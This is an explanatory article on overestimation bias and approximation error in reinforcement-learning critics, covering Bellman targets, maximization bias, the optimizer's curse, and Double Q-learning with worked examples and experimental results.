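# Overestimation bias and approximation error in learned critics

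## What a critic estimates and what counts as its error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards which actions to take. Many agents contain a critic, a learned function that takes in a situation, or a situation and a possible action, and outputs one number estimating future reward. The agent uses these estimates to choose actions or to adjust its rule for choosing them. Overestimation bias is the tendency of the estimates to exceed the rewards that follow. Approximation error is the error that remains because a function with shared parameters, fitted to limited data, cannot output the correct number everywhere.

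Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz investigated overestimation in 1993. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) found it in DQN, the deep reinforcement learning agent famous for playing Atari video games, and it was large in some games. Whether a critic's output is too high depends on the value it is compared with, and there are several possible comparison values, which can differ.

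### States, rewards and returns

At each time step, the agent receives a state s, which describes its situation, and takes an action a. It then receives a reward r, which is a single number, and a new state. A policy π is a rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions.

In the standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, the current state and action contain everything from the past that helps to predict the next state and reward. This assumption often doesn't hold in practice. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that an Atari agent receives a few processed screen images and never the full state of the game. If two situations produce identical images, the critic outputs the same number for both, which is at best an average of their values.

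The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow a given moment:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.5, rewards of 2, 0 and 5 give a return of 2 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.25. A reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. So if no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.99, no return can exceed 100, and a critic that outputs 400 is wrong whatever the policy.

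### Vπ, Qπ and Q*

The value of a state, Vπ(s), is the expected return when the agent starts in s and follows the policy π. The expected return is the average of all possible returns, weighted by their probabilities. The value of an action, Qπ(s, a), is the expected return when the agent takes a in s and follows π from then on. Q*(s, a) is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve after the agent takes a in s.

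The gap between Qπ and Q* can be large even in a toy problem. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses a corridor of three cells with an exit at each end. Leaving by the lower exit earns a reward of 1, every other step earns 0, and γ is 0.9. Q* for stepping down is therefore 1 in the lowest cell, 0.9 in the middle cell and 0.81 in the top cell. Suppose the agent steps down once from the middle cell and then follows a policy π that always steps up. It walks back up the corridor and leaves by the upper exit with no reward, so Qπ for that first step down is 0, while Q* is 0.9.

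### From the Bellman equation to a training target

A critic could learn by waiting for each episode to end and then fitting the returns, which is the Monte Carlo method. Most critics learn from single steps instead, and the justification is a rearrangement of the return. Taking γ outside the later terms gives

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ(rₜ₊₂ + γrₜ₊₃ + …) = rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

Averaging both sides under the policy π gives the Bellman equation:

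Qπ(s, a) = E[r + γQπ(s′, a′)]

Here E is the expected value, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action π chooses there. The best possible policy chooses the best action, so the equation becomes Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)].

Two substitutions turn this into a learning rule. The agent does not know the probabilities it would need for the expected value, so it uses the one transition it has just observed. It does not know Qπ(s′, a′) either, so it puts in the critic's current output for that pair. The result is the target, y = r + γQ(s′, a′), and the update moves the critic part of the way towards it:

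Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[y − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, and α is the step size.

Suppose the critic outputs 5 for the current pair and 6 for the next one, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, the temporal-difference error is 1.4, and the new output is 5.14. Whether this update reduces the critic's error depends on how accurate the 6 is. If the true value of the next pair is 4, and the reward and next pair are always the same, then the true value of the current pair is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The output was 0.4 too high before the update and is 0.54 too high after it. Training an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping, and it carries the error at the next pair into the target, multiplied by γ.

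Bootstrapping also takes time to carry information backwards. In Murphy's training run for the corridor, the lowest cell reaches its correct value of 1 in the first episode, the middle cell reaches 0.9 in the second, and the top cell reaches 0.81 in the third. Until then, the critic outputs 0 for stepping down from the top cell, which underestimates Q* by 0.81 only because the reward has not yet propagated back to that cell.

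### The parts of a deep reinforcement learning agent

Q-learning's target, taken from the equation for Q*, is the reward plus γ times the critic's highest output at the next state, regardless of which action the agent takes there. The critic's estimates converge to Q* if they are stored in a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, the agent keeps visiting every pair, and the step sizes shrink suitably. When the estimates are noisy, the maximum tends to select one that is too high.

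DQN (deep Q-network) replaces the table with a neural network. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained it to play seven games from screen pixels. The network takes in the last four frames and outputs one number for each available action. The agent takes the action with the highest number, except on a share of moves when it acts randomly to explore.

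A replay buffer stores past transitions, from which training draws random samples. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million frames and drew 32 transitions at a time. Random sampling breaks up the strong correlation between consecutive frames, and storing transitions lets training reuse them in many updates. A target network is a slowly updated copy of the critic that supplies the estimate inside the target. Without it, each update to the critic would also change the target the critic is trained to match.

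DQN needs no separate function to choose actions, because it can compare all of its outputs. This comparison doesn't work when actions are continuous, such as the torque on a robot's joint. An actor-critic agent therefore has an actor, which outputs the action, and a critic, which evaluates it. Training shifts the actor towards actions with higher evaluations. Here, "critic" also refers to DQN's Q-network.

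On-policy data come from the policy whose value the critic is estimating. Off-policy data come from other behaviour, such as earlier versions of the agent, deliberate exploration or the logs of another system. Replay buffers contain a lot of off-policy data. In offline learning the agent has only a fixed dataset, so it can never try an action to check whether the critic's high estimate was accurate.

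### Four comparison values

Suppose a critic outputs 7 for some action. After that action, the agent's current policy would earn 8 half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of 4. The best possible policy would earn 10. The target for the next update is 7.1.

| Comparison value | Its size | The output of 7 is |
|---|---|---|
| Qπ of the current policy | 4 | 3 too high |
| Q* | 10 | 3 too low |
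| One realised return | 0 or 8 | 7 too high or 1 too low |
| The critic's own target | 7.1 | 0.1 too low |

So the same estimate overestimates the policy's value by 3 and underestimates the optimal value by 3. Researchers use both standards, sometimes in one paper. The theorem of van Hasselt and colleagues measures overestimation against the optimal value, while their Atari plots compare DQN's outputs with the discounted returns of the policy it had learned. The distinction matters a good deal during learning, but it disappears if the critic equals Q* everywhere, because the policy that chooses the actions with the highest outputs is then optimal.

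Qπ is the natural choice when the question is what return an agent will obtain. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) defines value error as the critic's output minus Qπ, the true value of the policy under evaluation. Unqualified overestimation then means a value error that is positive on average.

"The policy" can be ambiguous. DQN's target assumes a policy that always takes the highest-rated action, but during most of its training the agent of Mnih and colleagues made a random move one time in ten. If random moves do harm, the returns during training are lower than the value the critic is meant to estimate. SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that uses the agent's actual next action in the target, learns the value of the policy including its exploratory moves. Bista (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that this often makes SARSA more cautious where mistakes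 are dangerous. Two critics can therefore give different values for the same action and both be correct, because they evaluate different policies.

A single realised return is weak evidence of whether a critic's estimate is right. In the example, no episode earns 4, so a perfect critic, which outputs 4, would differ from every individual return by 4. Checking the estimate requires an average over many episodes.

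The target is the easiest comparison to make, since training computes it anyway, and it is the most misleading. The Bellman error is the critic's output minus the one-step target computed from the same critic, averaged over what might happen next. Fujimoto and colleagues show how it relates to the value error, which they write as Δ:

Bellman error(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γE[Δ(s′, a′)]

If the critic is too high at both a state and the next one, the two errors largely cancel in the Bellman error. With γ = 0.99, a critic that is 1 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of only 0.01. A critic that is 1 too high or 1 too low at random has an expected absolute Bellman error of 1, as does a critic that is 100 too high everywhere. At this discount, an average Bellman error of 1 can correspond to an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

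Bellman error is an even weaker check on value error when the dataset has gaps. Suppose all rewards are zero, so every true value is zero, and the dataset contains one transition, from state A to state B. If γ is 0.9, a critic that outputs 10 for B and 9 for A has zero Bellman error on that transition, yet it is wrong by 9 at the only state-action pair in the dataset. Fujimoto and colleagues found the same mismatch with a million on-policy transitions from standard benchmark tasks. Training that minimised the Bellman error directly achieved the lowest Bellman error, but its value error was higher than that of a method that iterated towards fixed targets.

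### Bias, variance and shared error

Suppose four training runs that differ only in their random seeds produce estimates of 2, 6, 3 and 5 for an action whose true value is 4. The estimates vary widely but average to 4, so the critic has variance but no bias. If the estimates were instead 7, 7, 6 and 8, they would vary less but be too high by 3 on average, which is bias. Averaging over more runs would reduce the error from variance but would not remove the bias.

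The choice of target trades bias against variance. Monte Carlo returns are unbiased samples of the policy's value, as Bista explains, but they vary with every chance event from the current step to the end of the episode. The bootstrapped target varies less because it includes the randomness of only one step, but it is biased as long as the critic's estimate at the next state is wrong.

An average over states differs from an average over runs, and it can hide large errors in individual states. A critic that is 5 too high in half of all states and 5 too low in the rest has an average error of zero but is unreliable in every state. The agent's behaviour depends on how errors are distributed over the actions it must choose between. If two actions have true values of 4 and 3.5 and the critic outputs 104 and 103.5, it is wrong by 100 on each, but the agent still picks the better action. If the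 critic instead outputs 3.6 and 3.9, it is wrong by only 0.4 on each, but the agent picks the worse action.

Van Hasselt and colleagues likewise note that overestimating all values by the same amount preserves the ranking of actions and should not harm the policy. They add that in practice the errors differ between states and actions, and bootstrapping spreads wrong information about their relative values. Conversely, good play shows that the critic ranks actions usefully in the states the agent visits, but gives almost no information about the overall level of its outputs. An error shared by all values is hard to detect because it barely changes the Bellman error and need not change the agent's choices.

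### The units of the output

A critic can only estimate returns of the reward it was trained on, and in the best-known experiments that reward differed from the game score. Because scores vary widely between Atari games, Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, which let them use one learning rate for all the games. They kept the real scores for evaluation. They noted that the agent can no longer tell a large reward from a small one. In Castro's example, rewards of 1 and 1,000 look the same.

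Clipping rewards changes the objective as well as the scale. If every non-zero reward in a game is larger than 1, clipping amounts to maximising how often rewards arrive instead of their sum, according to *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). *Return-based Scaling* (2021) points out that this often does little harm, because many Atari games are built so that collecting many rewards of any size is a good strategy. But no conversion factor turns the critic's output back into points, since an estimate of 12 may stand for twelve small rewards or twelve large ones.

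Discounting widens the gap between a critic's estimates and reported scores because, as Castro observes, researchers train agents on discounted rewards but report undiscounted scores. If a game gives 50 points on each of 1,000 steps, the final score is 50,000. With rewards clipped to 1 and γ = 0.99, the correct value at the start is almost exactly 100, so a critic that outputs 100 has almost no error.

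Software settings can also change which future rewards a critic estimates. Some Atari games give the player several lives, and an option ends the training episode whenever the player loses one. A critic trained with this option estimates only the rewards up to the next lost life. Castro reports that two common software libraries turn this option on by default and two others leave it off.

Other methods keep the size of the rewards and rescale what the network has to learn. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) introduced Pop-Art, which shifts and rescales the targets to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With the reward sizes preserved, its agent learned in the game Time Pilot to quickly shoot down a mothership, which is worth many points. The network's raw output is in normalised units, and multiplying it by the recorded standard deviation and adding the recorded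 average converts it back. With an average of 200 and a standard deviation of 50, a raw output of 0.3 means 215.

Squashing, which compresses large values with a non-linear function, is harder to undo. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes several later Atari agents, including Agent57, that learn action values squashed in this way. The square root can serve as a simple stand-in for the function. If an action earns 0 or 100 with equal probability, its expected return is 50. A critic that perfectly fits the average of the square roots outputs 5, and squaring this gives 25, which is half of the expected return.

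The statement "the agent expects 7" is thus incomplete without the policy, the reward, the discount and the point at which rewards stop being counted. Even when these are specified, the critic's output may differ from the true value. Some designers deliberately train the critic towards a lower bound on the true value, or raise its output where the agent has little experience. The agent acts on the output in all these cases, which raises the question of when an observer may read it as the agent's expectation.

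## Maximization bias: why the largest of several noisy estimates is too high

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions, both with a true value of 0. The critic's estimate for each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. Each estimate is correct on average, but the larger of the two is not:

| First estimate | Second estimate | Larger estimate |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
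| +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the larger estimate averages 0.5, even though the action it belongs to is worth 0. This is maximization bias, the upward bias that comes from using the largest of several noisy estimates to estimate the largest true value. Q-learning is subject to it at every update because its target includes the critic's highest output at the next state.

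### The average maximum and the maximum average

*Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, 2010) distinguishes the highest of the average estimates, maxₐ E[Q(a)], from the average of the highest estimate, E[maxₐ Q(a)]. Both averages are over repetitions of the same learning experiment with fresh randomness. Q-learning needs the first quantity, but it takes the maximum before any averaging, so the value it uses equals the second on average. According to *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (Wagenbach and Sabatelli, 2022), the distinction goes back to a 1961 paper by Clark on the greatest of a set of random variables.

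The second quantity can never be smaller than the first. Pick any action b. In every repetition the highest estimate is at least Q(b), so the average highest estimate is at least the average of Q(b). That is true of every action, including the one with the highest average, and therefore

E[maxₐ Q(a)] ≥ maxₐ E[Q(a)]

This is a case of Jensen's inequality. For a convex function, the average of the outputs is at least the output at the average input. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points, and taking a maximum is convex. In the example, the pairs (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) both have a maximum of 1, while their average is the pair (0, 0), whose maximum is 0.

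The two sides are equal only if the action with the highest average also has the highest estimate in every repetition. Otherwise, the left side is larger. The inequality is about averages, so a particular maximum can still be too low, as in one of the four cases above.

### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

Auctions produce the same effect. Thaler (1988) traces the "winner's curse" to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who described it in 1971. Several companies bid for drilling rights that are worth the same to all of them, and each company has an unbiased estimate of that worth. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, and its estimate tends to be too high. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* explains that a naive bidder relies on an estimate that is correct on average and overlooks that it wins only when its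 estimate is the highest. Thaler also describes auctions of coin jars that each held $8, where the average winning bid was $10.01.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, applied the argument about many bidders to one decision maker with many options. The decision maker estimates the value of each option and picks the one with the highest estimate. The disappointment is that estimate minus the option's true value. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, treat the optimizer's curse and maximization bias as the same thing.

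Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the average disappointment cannot be negative. Call the chosen option i and the truly best option j. The estimate for i is at least as high as the estimate for j, because the decision maker chose i. The true value of i is at most that of j, because j is best. So the estimate for i exceeds i's true value by at least as much as the estimate for j exceeds j's true value. The excess for j averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased and j does not depend on them, so the excess for i averages at least zero.

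Ben-Haim also reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for the size of the effect. When the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. It grows in proportion to the standard deviation, so with ten options and a standard deviation of 20 it would be about 31.

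Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that combines each estimate with a prior belief about the option's value, which pulls extreme estimates back towards what was plausible beforehand. Choosing by the combined values removes the expected disappointment if the prior is right. Ben-Haim objects that the decision maker needs a source for these probabilities. Standard Q-learning uses the highest output in the target without any such correction.

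### The bias in one Q-learning update

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the size of the bias in a single Q-learning update. They wanted to explain why Q-learning often failed when a neural network or other function approximator replaced the table, even when the approximator could represent a good solution.

In their model, all n actions in the next state have the same true value. The critic's output for each action is off by an independent random error, uniform between −ε and ε, so the highest output exceeds the true value by the largest of the n errors.

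To find the average of that largest error, first rescale the errors to lie between 0 and 1. The largest of n independent uniform numbers is below u with probability uⁿ, which gives it an average of n/(n + 1). Scaling back to the original range gives

2ε × n/(n + 1) − ε = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

The target multiplies the next state's value by γ, and the reward is the same with or without the errors. So one update's target is too high on average by

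c = γε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

With ε = 0.1, n = 5 and γ = 0.9, the bias c is 0.06. With two actions, the bias is a third of γε. It approaches γε as the number of actions grows, but cannot exceed it because no error is larger than ε. Normally distributed errors are unbounded, so the bias keeps growing with the number of actions, though more and more slowly.

The size of the bias depends on how the errors are related. If the two estimates in the opening example always err in the same direction, both are +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so the maximum is correct on average. If they always err in opposite directions, one of them is always +1 and the bias is 1, twice what it is when the errors are independent. The outputs of a single network share most of their parameters, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Thrun and Schwartz acknowledge that function approximation errors generally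 depend on one another, and that the effect on overestimation is difficult to quantify.

### Equal actions and clear winners

The formula for c gives the largest bias this kind of error can produce, which occurs when all the actions are equally good. If the best action is better than every other by more than 2ε, the errors cannot change which output is highest. The maximum is then always the best action's estimate, which is right on average, so the bias is zero.

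Most cases lie in between. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ and normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced the original results, which came from a faulty simulation, with these:

| Separation Δ | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
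| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper printed 0.22 for a separation of 1, so the effect fades considerably more slowly than its readers would have thought.

Disappointment is the highest estimate minus the true value of the chosen option, which may not be the best one. At a separation of 1, the highest estimate exceeds the best option's value by only about 0.22, which happens to be the figure the correction withdrew. The remaining 0.32 of the disappointment is the average loss from choosing a worse option. A critic's error splits in the same way. Its error relative to Q* includes only the inflation of the maximum, while its error relative to the true value of the policy that takes the highest-rated action also includes the loss from that policy's wrong choices. Nagarajan and colleagues use the second measure for Q-learning.

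How close the bias comes to its maximum in real problems depends on the task. Thrun and Schwartz expected a bias near c in navigation with small movements, where many moves lead to almost equally good places. They expected it to be closer to zero in games, where usually only a few of the available moves are good.

### Errors without randomness

The 1993 calculation treats errors as random draws. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved a result in 2016 that needs no probabilities. Take a state with m actions, at least two, that all have the same optimal value V*(s). Suppose the critic's errors for these actions add up to zero but are not all zero, and let C be the average of the squared errors. Then

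maxₐ Q(s, a) ≥ V*(s) + √(C/(m − 1))

If the errors add up to zero and are not all zero, at least one is positive, so the maximum is too high. The theorem gives the minimum overestimate. For a given average squared error C, the largest positive error is smallest when one action has a large negative error and the other m − 1 actions share the balancing positive error equally. If each positive error is x, the negative error is −(m − 1)x, and the average squared error is (m − 1)x². Setting this equal to C gives x = √(C/(m − 1)).

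With five actions, errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.4 reach the bound exactly, because C is 0.04 and √(0.04/4) is 0.1. Reversing the signs leaves C unchanged but raises the largest error to 0.4.

The errors can depend on one another in any way, and the bound holds for every set of estimates that meets the conditions, whereas the 1993 result holds only on average. However, the errors within the state must sum to exactly zero. The opening example meets this condition when one estimate is +1 and the other is −1, but not when both are −1. If a critic's outputs for a state are all far too low, it need not overestimate any value there.

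The bound also shrinks as the number of actions grows, although the bias itself normally increases. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this to the very specific errors needed to reach the bound. In their simulation with independent normal errors, the bias rose with the number of actions, as it does in Smith and Winkler's figures.

Van Hasselt and colleagues then showed the effect in an example without noise. The state is a number between −6 and 6, and all ten actions have the same true value in any given state. That value follows a sine wave in one version and a bell-shaped curve in the others. For each action, they fitted a polynomial to the exact true values at the whole-number states, leaving out two neighbouring states. The gap was in a different place for each action, so the ten polynomials differed even though they approximated the same curve. In almost every state, the highest polynomial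 lay above the true value.

Polynomials of degree 6 were not flexible enough to match even the values they were fitted to. Polynomials of degree 9 matched those values but were further from the curve between them, and the overestimation got worse. Thrun and Schwartz had attributed overestimation to approximation error that no amount of training removes, and van Hasselt's 2010 paper had attributed it to random rewards and transitions. The degree-9 example had neither, and limited data was enough to cause overestimation. The Atari games in which van Hasselt and colleagues measured DQN's overestimation are also deterministic.

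### Accumulation through bootstrapping

Both the 1993 formula and the 2016 theorem describe the maximum at one state. Bootstrapping passes the resulting error on to earlier states, where another maximization can add to it. Suppose the bias from one update is c. At the state before, the target inherits γc from the later state and gains another c from its own maximum, for a total of c + γc. One state earlier the total is c + γc + γ²c. If this continues, it approaches

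c/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.1, n = 5 and γ = 0.9, the bias is 0.06 after one step, 0.114 after two and about 0.163 after three, and its limit is 0.6. So errors that average zero and never exceed 0.1 can make a value too high by six times their maximum size. Raising γ to 0.99 increases the one-step bias only to 0.066, but it increases the limit to 6.6.

Thrun and Schwartz derive the same sum for a path that leads to a goal. They assume that every state on the path offers equally good actions and that the approximator makes new errors of the same size at each state. A state with one clearly best action adds no bias and multiplies the bias it inherits by γ. At γ = 0.9, ten such states in a row would reduce an inherited bias of 0.6 to about 0.21. The limit of 0.6 is therefore the largest bias possible in this model, and a path that includes some of these states has a smaller one.

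Nagarajan and colleagues describe the spread of overestimated values as a positive feedback loop. In the calculation above, the overestimation is bounded because ε is fixed and γ is below 1. The bound rises if the critic's errors grow with its outputs.

An experiment by Wagenbach and Sabatelli suggests that this can happen. They trained DQN to balance a pole on a cart, a task that gives a reward of 1 per step for at most 200 steps. With γ = 0.999, the best possible discounted return from the start is about 181, and the critic's estimate exceeded it by 1,459 on average. With γ = 0.97, the best possible return is about 34 and the excess was 3.5. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is 30 times larger at the higher discount, but the measured bias was about 420 times larger. Adding up a constant bias over more steps explains only part of this increase. Either the errors grew or some other instability of bootstrapping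 contributed. Wagenbach and Sabatelli call their results preliminary and did not separate these causes.

### Effects on the agent's choices

Maximization bias can change the ranking of actions because its size depends on how many actions in the next state have nearly equal values and how noisy their estimates are. An action can look better than it is merely because it leads to a state with many actions whose values are uncertain.

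Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018) gives an example of this bias. From state A, going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left also gives a reward of 0 but leads to state B, where each of many actions ends the episode with a random reward that has a mean of −0.1 and a variance of 1. Going left is therefore worth −0.1, which is worse than going right on average. But after a few tries, some action at B will usually have produced high rewards by luck, so the highest estimate at B is positive and left looks better than right.

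The Q-learning agent in this example made a random move 10% of the time, so it went left in at least 5% of episodes. Averaged over 10,000 runs, it strongly favoured left at first. Even after long training, it went left about 5 percentage points more often than was optimal. The step size stayed at 0.1, so each new random reward kept disturbing the estimates. Under the conditions that guarantee convergence to Q*, which include shrinking step sizes, the noise averages out and the bias disappears.

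The errors of a function approximator need not average out. Thrun and Schwartz asked how accurate the approximator must be for an agent to find a goal when reaching it gives a reward of 1, all other rewards are zero, and every action has a fixed outcome. The correct value is 1 for the final action and falls to γ, γ² and so on with each step away from the goal. The agent moves towards higher values, so the estimates must rise along the path to the goal.

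If every update on the path has the full bias c, this fails when c exceeds 1 − γ. The value should drop from 1 to γ one step back from the final action, but a bias above that threshold makes it rise instead. With five actions and ε = 0.1, Thrun and Schwartz therefore expect learning to fail for any γ above about 0.94.

Their second condition is more generous to the learner. It assumes that every later value on a path of L steps is already correct and that the bias enters only at the first step. Far from the goal, though, the correct values of neighbouring states are very close together, and a small bias is enough to put them in the wrong order. Thrun and Schwartz calculated the largest ε that leaves the order intact on average, assuming the most favourable choice of γ:

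| Number of actions | L = 10 | L = 60 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12991 | 0.01886 | 0.01120 | 0.00110 |
| 5 | 0.06495 | 0.00943 | 0.00560 | 0.00055 |
| 10 | 0.05292 | 0.00768 | 0.00456 | 0.00045 |

With five actions and a path of 60 steps, the errors must stay below 0.00943, which is less than 1% of the reward. These limits hold for equally good actions with independent, uniform errors, and much larger errors would be acceptable in a task with clear best moves. Keeping the errors below the limit doesn't guarantee success.

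Thrun and Schwartz tested the prediction on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The robot sensed the distance and direction of both and had five actions. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for a collision. They tried six kinds of function approximator, with a separate approximator for each action. The most successful kind stored past examples and interpolated between them, but even with it, learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. Two kinds of neural network never did better than chance.

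The most striking overestimates came from a network with linear output units and a hidden layer of radial basis functions, each of which responds to inputs near a particular point. Its estimates frequently exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return in this task could be higher than 1. A network with the same kind of hidden layer but sigmoidal outputs was among the better performers. Unlike a linear unit, a sigmoid has a bounded output, which limits how high the estimates can go.

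The formula for accumulated bias gives an excess of 10 only if the errors are sizeable. With five actions, ε would have to be about 0.3 at γ = 0.98 and about 1.7 at γ = 0.9. Thrun and Schwartz diagnosed overestimation from the values during learning. They did not run the same networks without the maximum, so other problems with bootstrapping may have contributed. The experiment also violated many assumptions of their analysis, including the absence of costs, and they took the similar outcome as a sign that the effect extends beyond the simplified model.

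They also pointed out that this bias differs from the optimism that some designers add on purpose to encourage exploration, since it can keep an agent from ever learning the best policy. Their suggested remedies included targets that rely more on observed rewards and less on estimates, an artificial penalty on each action to offset the expected bias, and approximators that output low values where data are sparse. All of these still take the maximum over the estimates. Sutton and Barto attribute the bias to using the same samples both to choose the best-looking action and to estimate its value, which suggests using separate samples for the two.

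## Double Q-learning: choosing an action with one estimate and valuing it with another

In the earlier example of two actions worth 0, the larger of the two noisy estimates averaged 0.5. Suppose the agent has a second set of estimates, B, made from different samples than the first set, A. It picks the action with the higher estimate in A but takes that action's value from B. The random error that made the action's estimate higher in A doesn't carry over to B, so the value from B averages 0, which is correct.

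Van Hasselt called this method the double estimator. It depends on the two sets having independent errors. If B were a copy of A, the value taken from B would be A's maximum, with all of its bias.

### Why the double estimator can be too low

Suppose one action is worth 1 and the other 0, and noise in A makes the worse action look better 20% of the time. B's estimates are independent of the choice, so they average 1 when the better action is chosen and 0 when the worse one is. The expected estimate of the chosen action's value is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, which is below the largest true value of 1.

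The same argument works for any number of actions. The expected output is an average of the true values, weighted by how often A picks each action, so it cannot exceed the largest true value. It equals that value only if A always picks one of the best actions.

When all actions are equally good, the double estimator therefore has no bias, while the ordinary maximum is at its most biased. When one action is so much better that noise never makes another look best, neither method is biased. Between these extremes, the maximum overestimates and the double estimator underestimates, sometimes by a larger amount. In Smith and Winkler's simulation with options spaced 1 apart, where the maximum was about 0.22 too high, a double estimator with an equally noisy second set would be about 0.32 too low. If the agent has to split a fixed number of samples between the two sets, each set is noisier and wrong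 choices become more common.

Zhu and Rigotti (2021), in *Self-correcting Q-Learning*, state that the double estimator is unbiased in the sense that its output equals, on average, the true value of the action it selected. It avoids the overestimation caused by taking a maximum, but it is still biased downwards as an estimate of the best action's value because it sometimes selects a worse action.

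### The update rule

Double Q-learning keeps two tables of estimates, Qᴬ and Qᴮ, and picks one at random to update after each transition. If it picks Qᴬ, the update is

a* = argmaxₐ Qᴬ(s′, a)

Qᴬ(s, a) ← Qᴬ(s, a) + α[r + γQᴮ(s′, a*) − Qᴬ(s, a)]

Here argmax means the action with the highest value. If it picks Qᴮ, the tables swap roles.

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the next state has two actions, with estimated values of 6 and 4 under Qᴬ and 3 and 5 under Qᴮ. Q-learning with Qᴬ alone would use a target of 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. Double Q-learning uses Qᴬ to choose the first action, then uses Qᴮ's value for that action rather than Qᴮ's maximum of 5, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7.

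Each transition trains only one table, so the two tables learn from separate samples. Errors can still pass between them because each table's targets contain the other's outputs. The proof about the double estimator assumes independent, unbiased estimates, so it describes the algorithm only approximately.

Van Hasselt chose actions using the average of the two tables and argued that the method therefore uses data as efficiently as Q-learning. *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (Weng, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) notes that each table learns from only half of the samples, which can slow learning at first. Both tables converge to Q* under conditions similar to those for Q-learning, so the two algorithms differ in their errors before convergence.

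### Roulette and a grid world

Those errors can last a long time. Van Hasselt modelled roulette as one state with 171 actions. Of these, 170 are different $1 bets, and the other is walking away, which ends the game and is worth 0. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average and returns the player to the same state, so the best policy is to walk away at once. The discount factor was 0.95, and each trial updated all the actions.

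After 100,000 trials, Q-learning with a linear learning rate (a step size of 1/n at the nth update) valued every bet at $22.63 to $22.67. When the step size shrank more slowly, as 1/n^0.8, the values were $9.58 to $9.64. Double Q-learning converged much faster and did not significantly underestimate the values.

Roulette is close to the worst case for maximization bias because the bets are almost equally good and their payouts are very noisy. All 170 bets also lead back to the same state, so one inflated maximum raises all their targets. This explains why their values were so close together. The shared error doesn't affect comparisons between bets, but walking away ends the episode, so its value isn't inflated. The agent therefore gets the only important comparison wrong and values betting above walking away.

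The step size explains why the error lasted. With steps of 1/n and a discount factor of 0.95, an overestimate shared by all the bets shrinks roughly in proportion to n^−0.05. Even with no new bias, 100,000 trials would remove less than half of an early overestimate. Q-learning is still guaranteed to converge here, but too slowly for the guarantee to be of much practical use.

Van Hasselt's other experiment used a grid of nine cells, with the start in one corner and the goal in the opposite corner. Every step before the goal gave a reward of −12 or +10 with equal probability, so the average was −1. Any action at the goal gave +5 and ended the episode. The best policy takes five actions and earns 0.2 per step on average, and the correct value at the start is about 0.36.

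Double Q-learning earned clearly higher rewards than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate of the start state's value was hardly closer to the correct value of 0.36 than Q-learning's. Its policy was better because it ranked the actions better, even though the overall level of its estimates was still wrong.

Zhu and Rigotti repeated the grid experiment with three levels of randomness in the rewards, keeping the average the same. Double Q-learning underestimated the value at the start in all three versions. It earned more than Q-learning when the rewards varied a lot or moderately, but the difference was small when they varied little. In a task with fixed rewards, where the agent had to walk along a cliff without falling off, Double Q-learning had no advantage, and it did much worse than Q-learning when exploration decreased over time. Zhu and Rigotti suggest that alternating between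 two tables may be the reason.

In a test on Sutton and Barto's left-or-right example, Double Q-learning went left about 1 percentage point too often at the end of training, compared with about 5 for Q-learning.

These results fit a rule of thumb in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Weighted Q-Learning* (2020). Double Q-learning's underestimation tends to help when action values are very similar, as in highly random environments with long horizons or many actions. Q-learning's overestimation can be harmless or even useful when the values are far apart.

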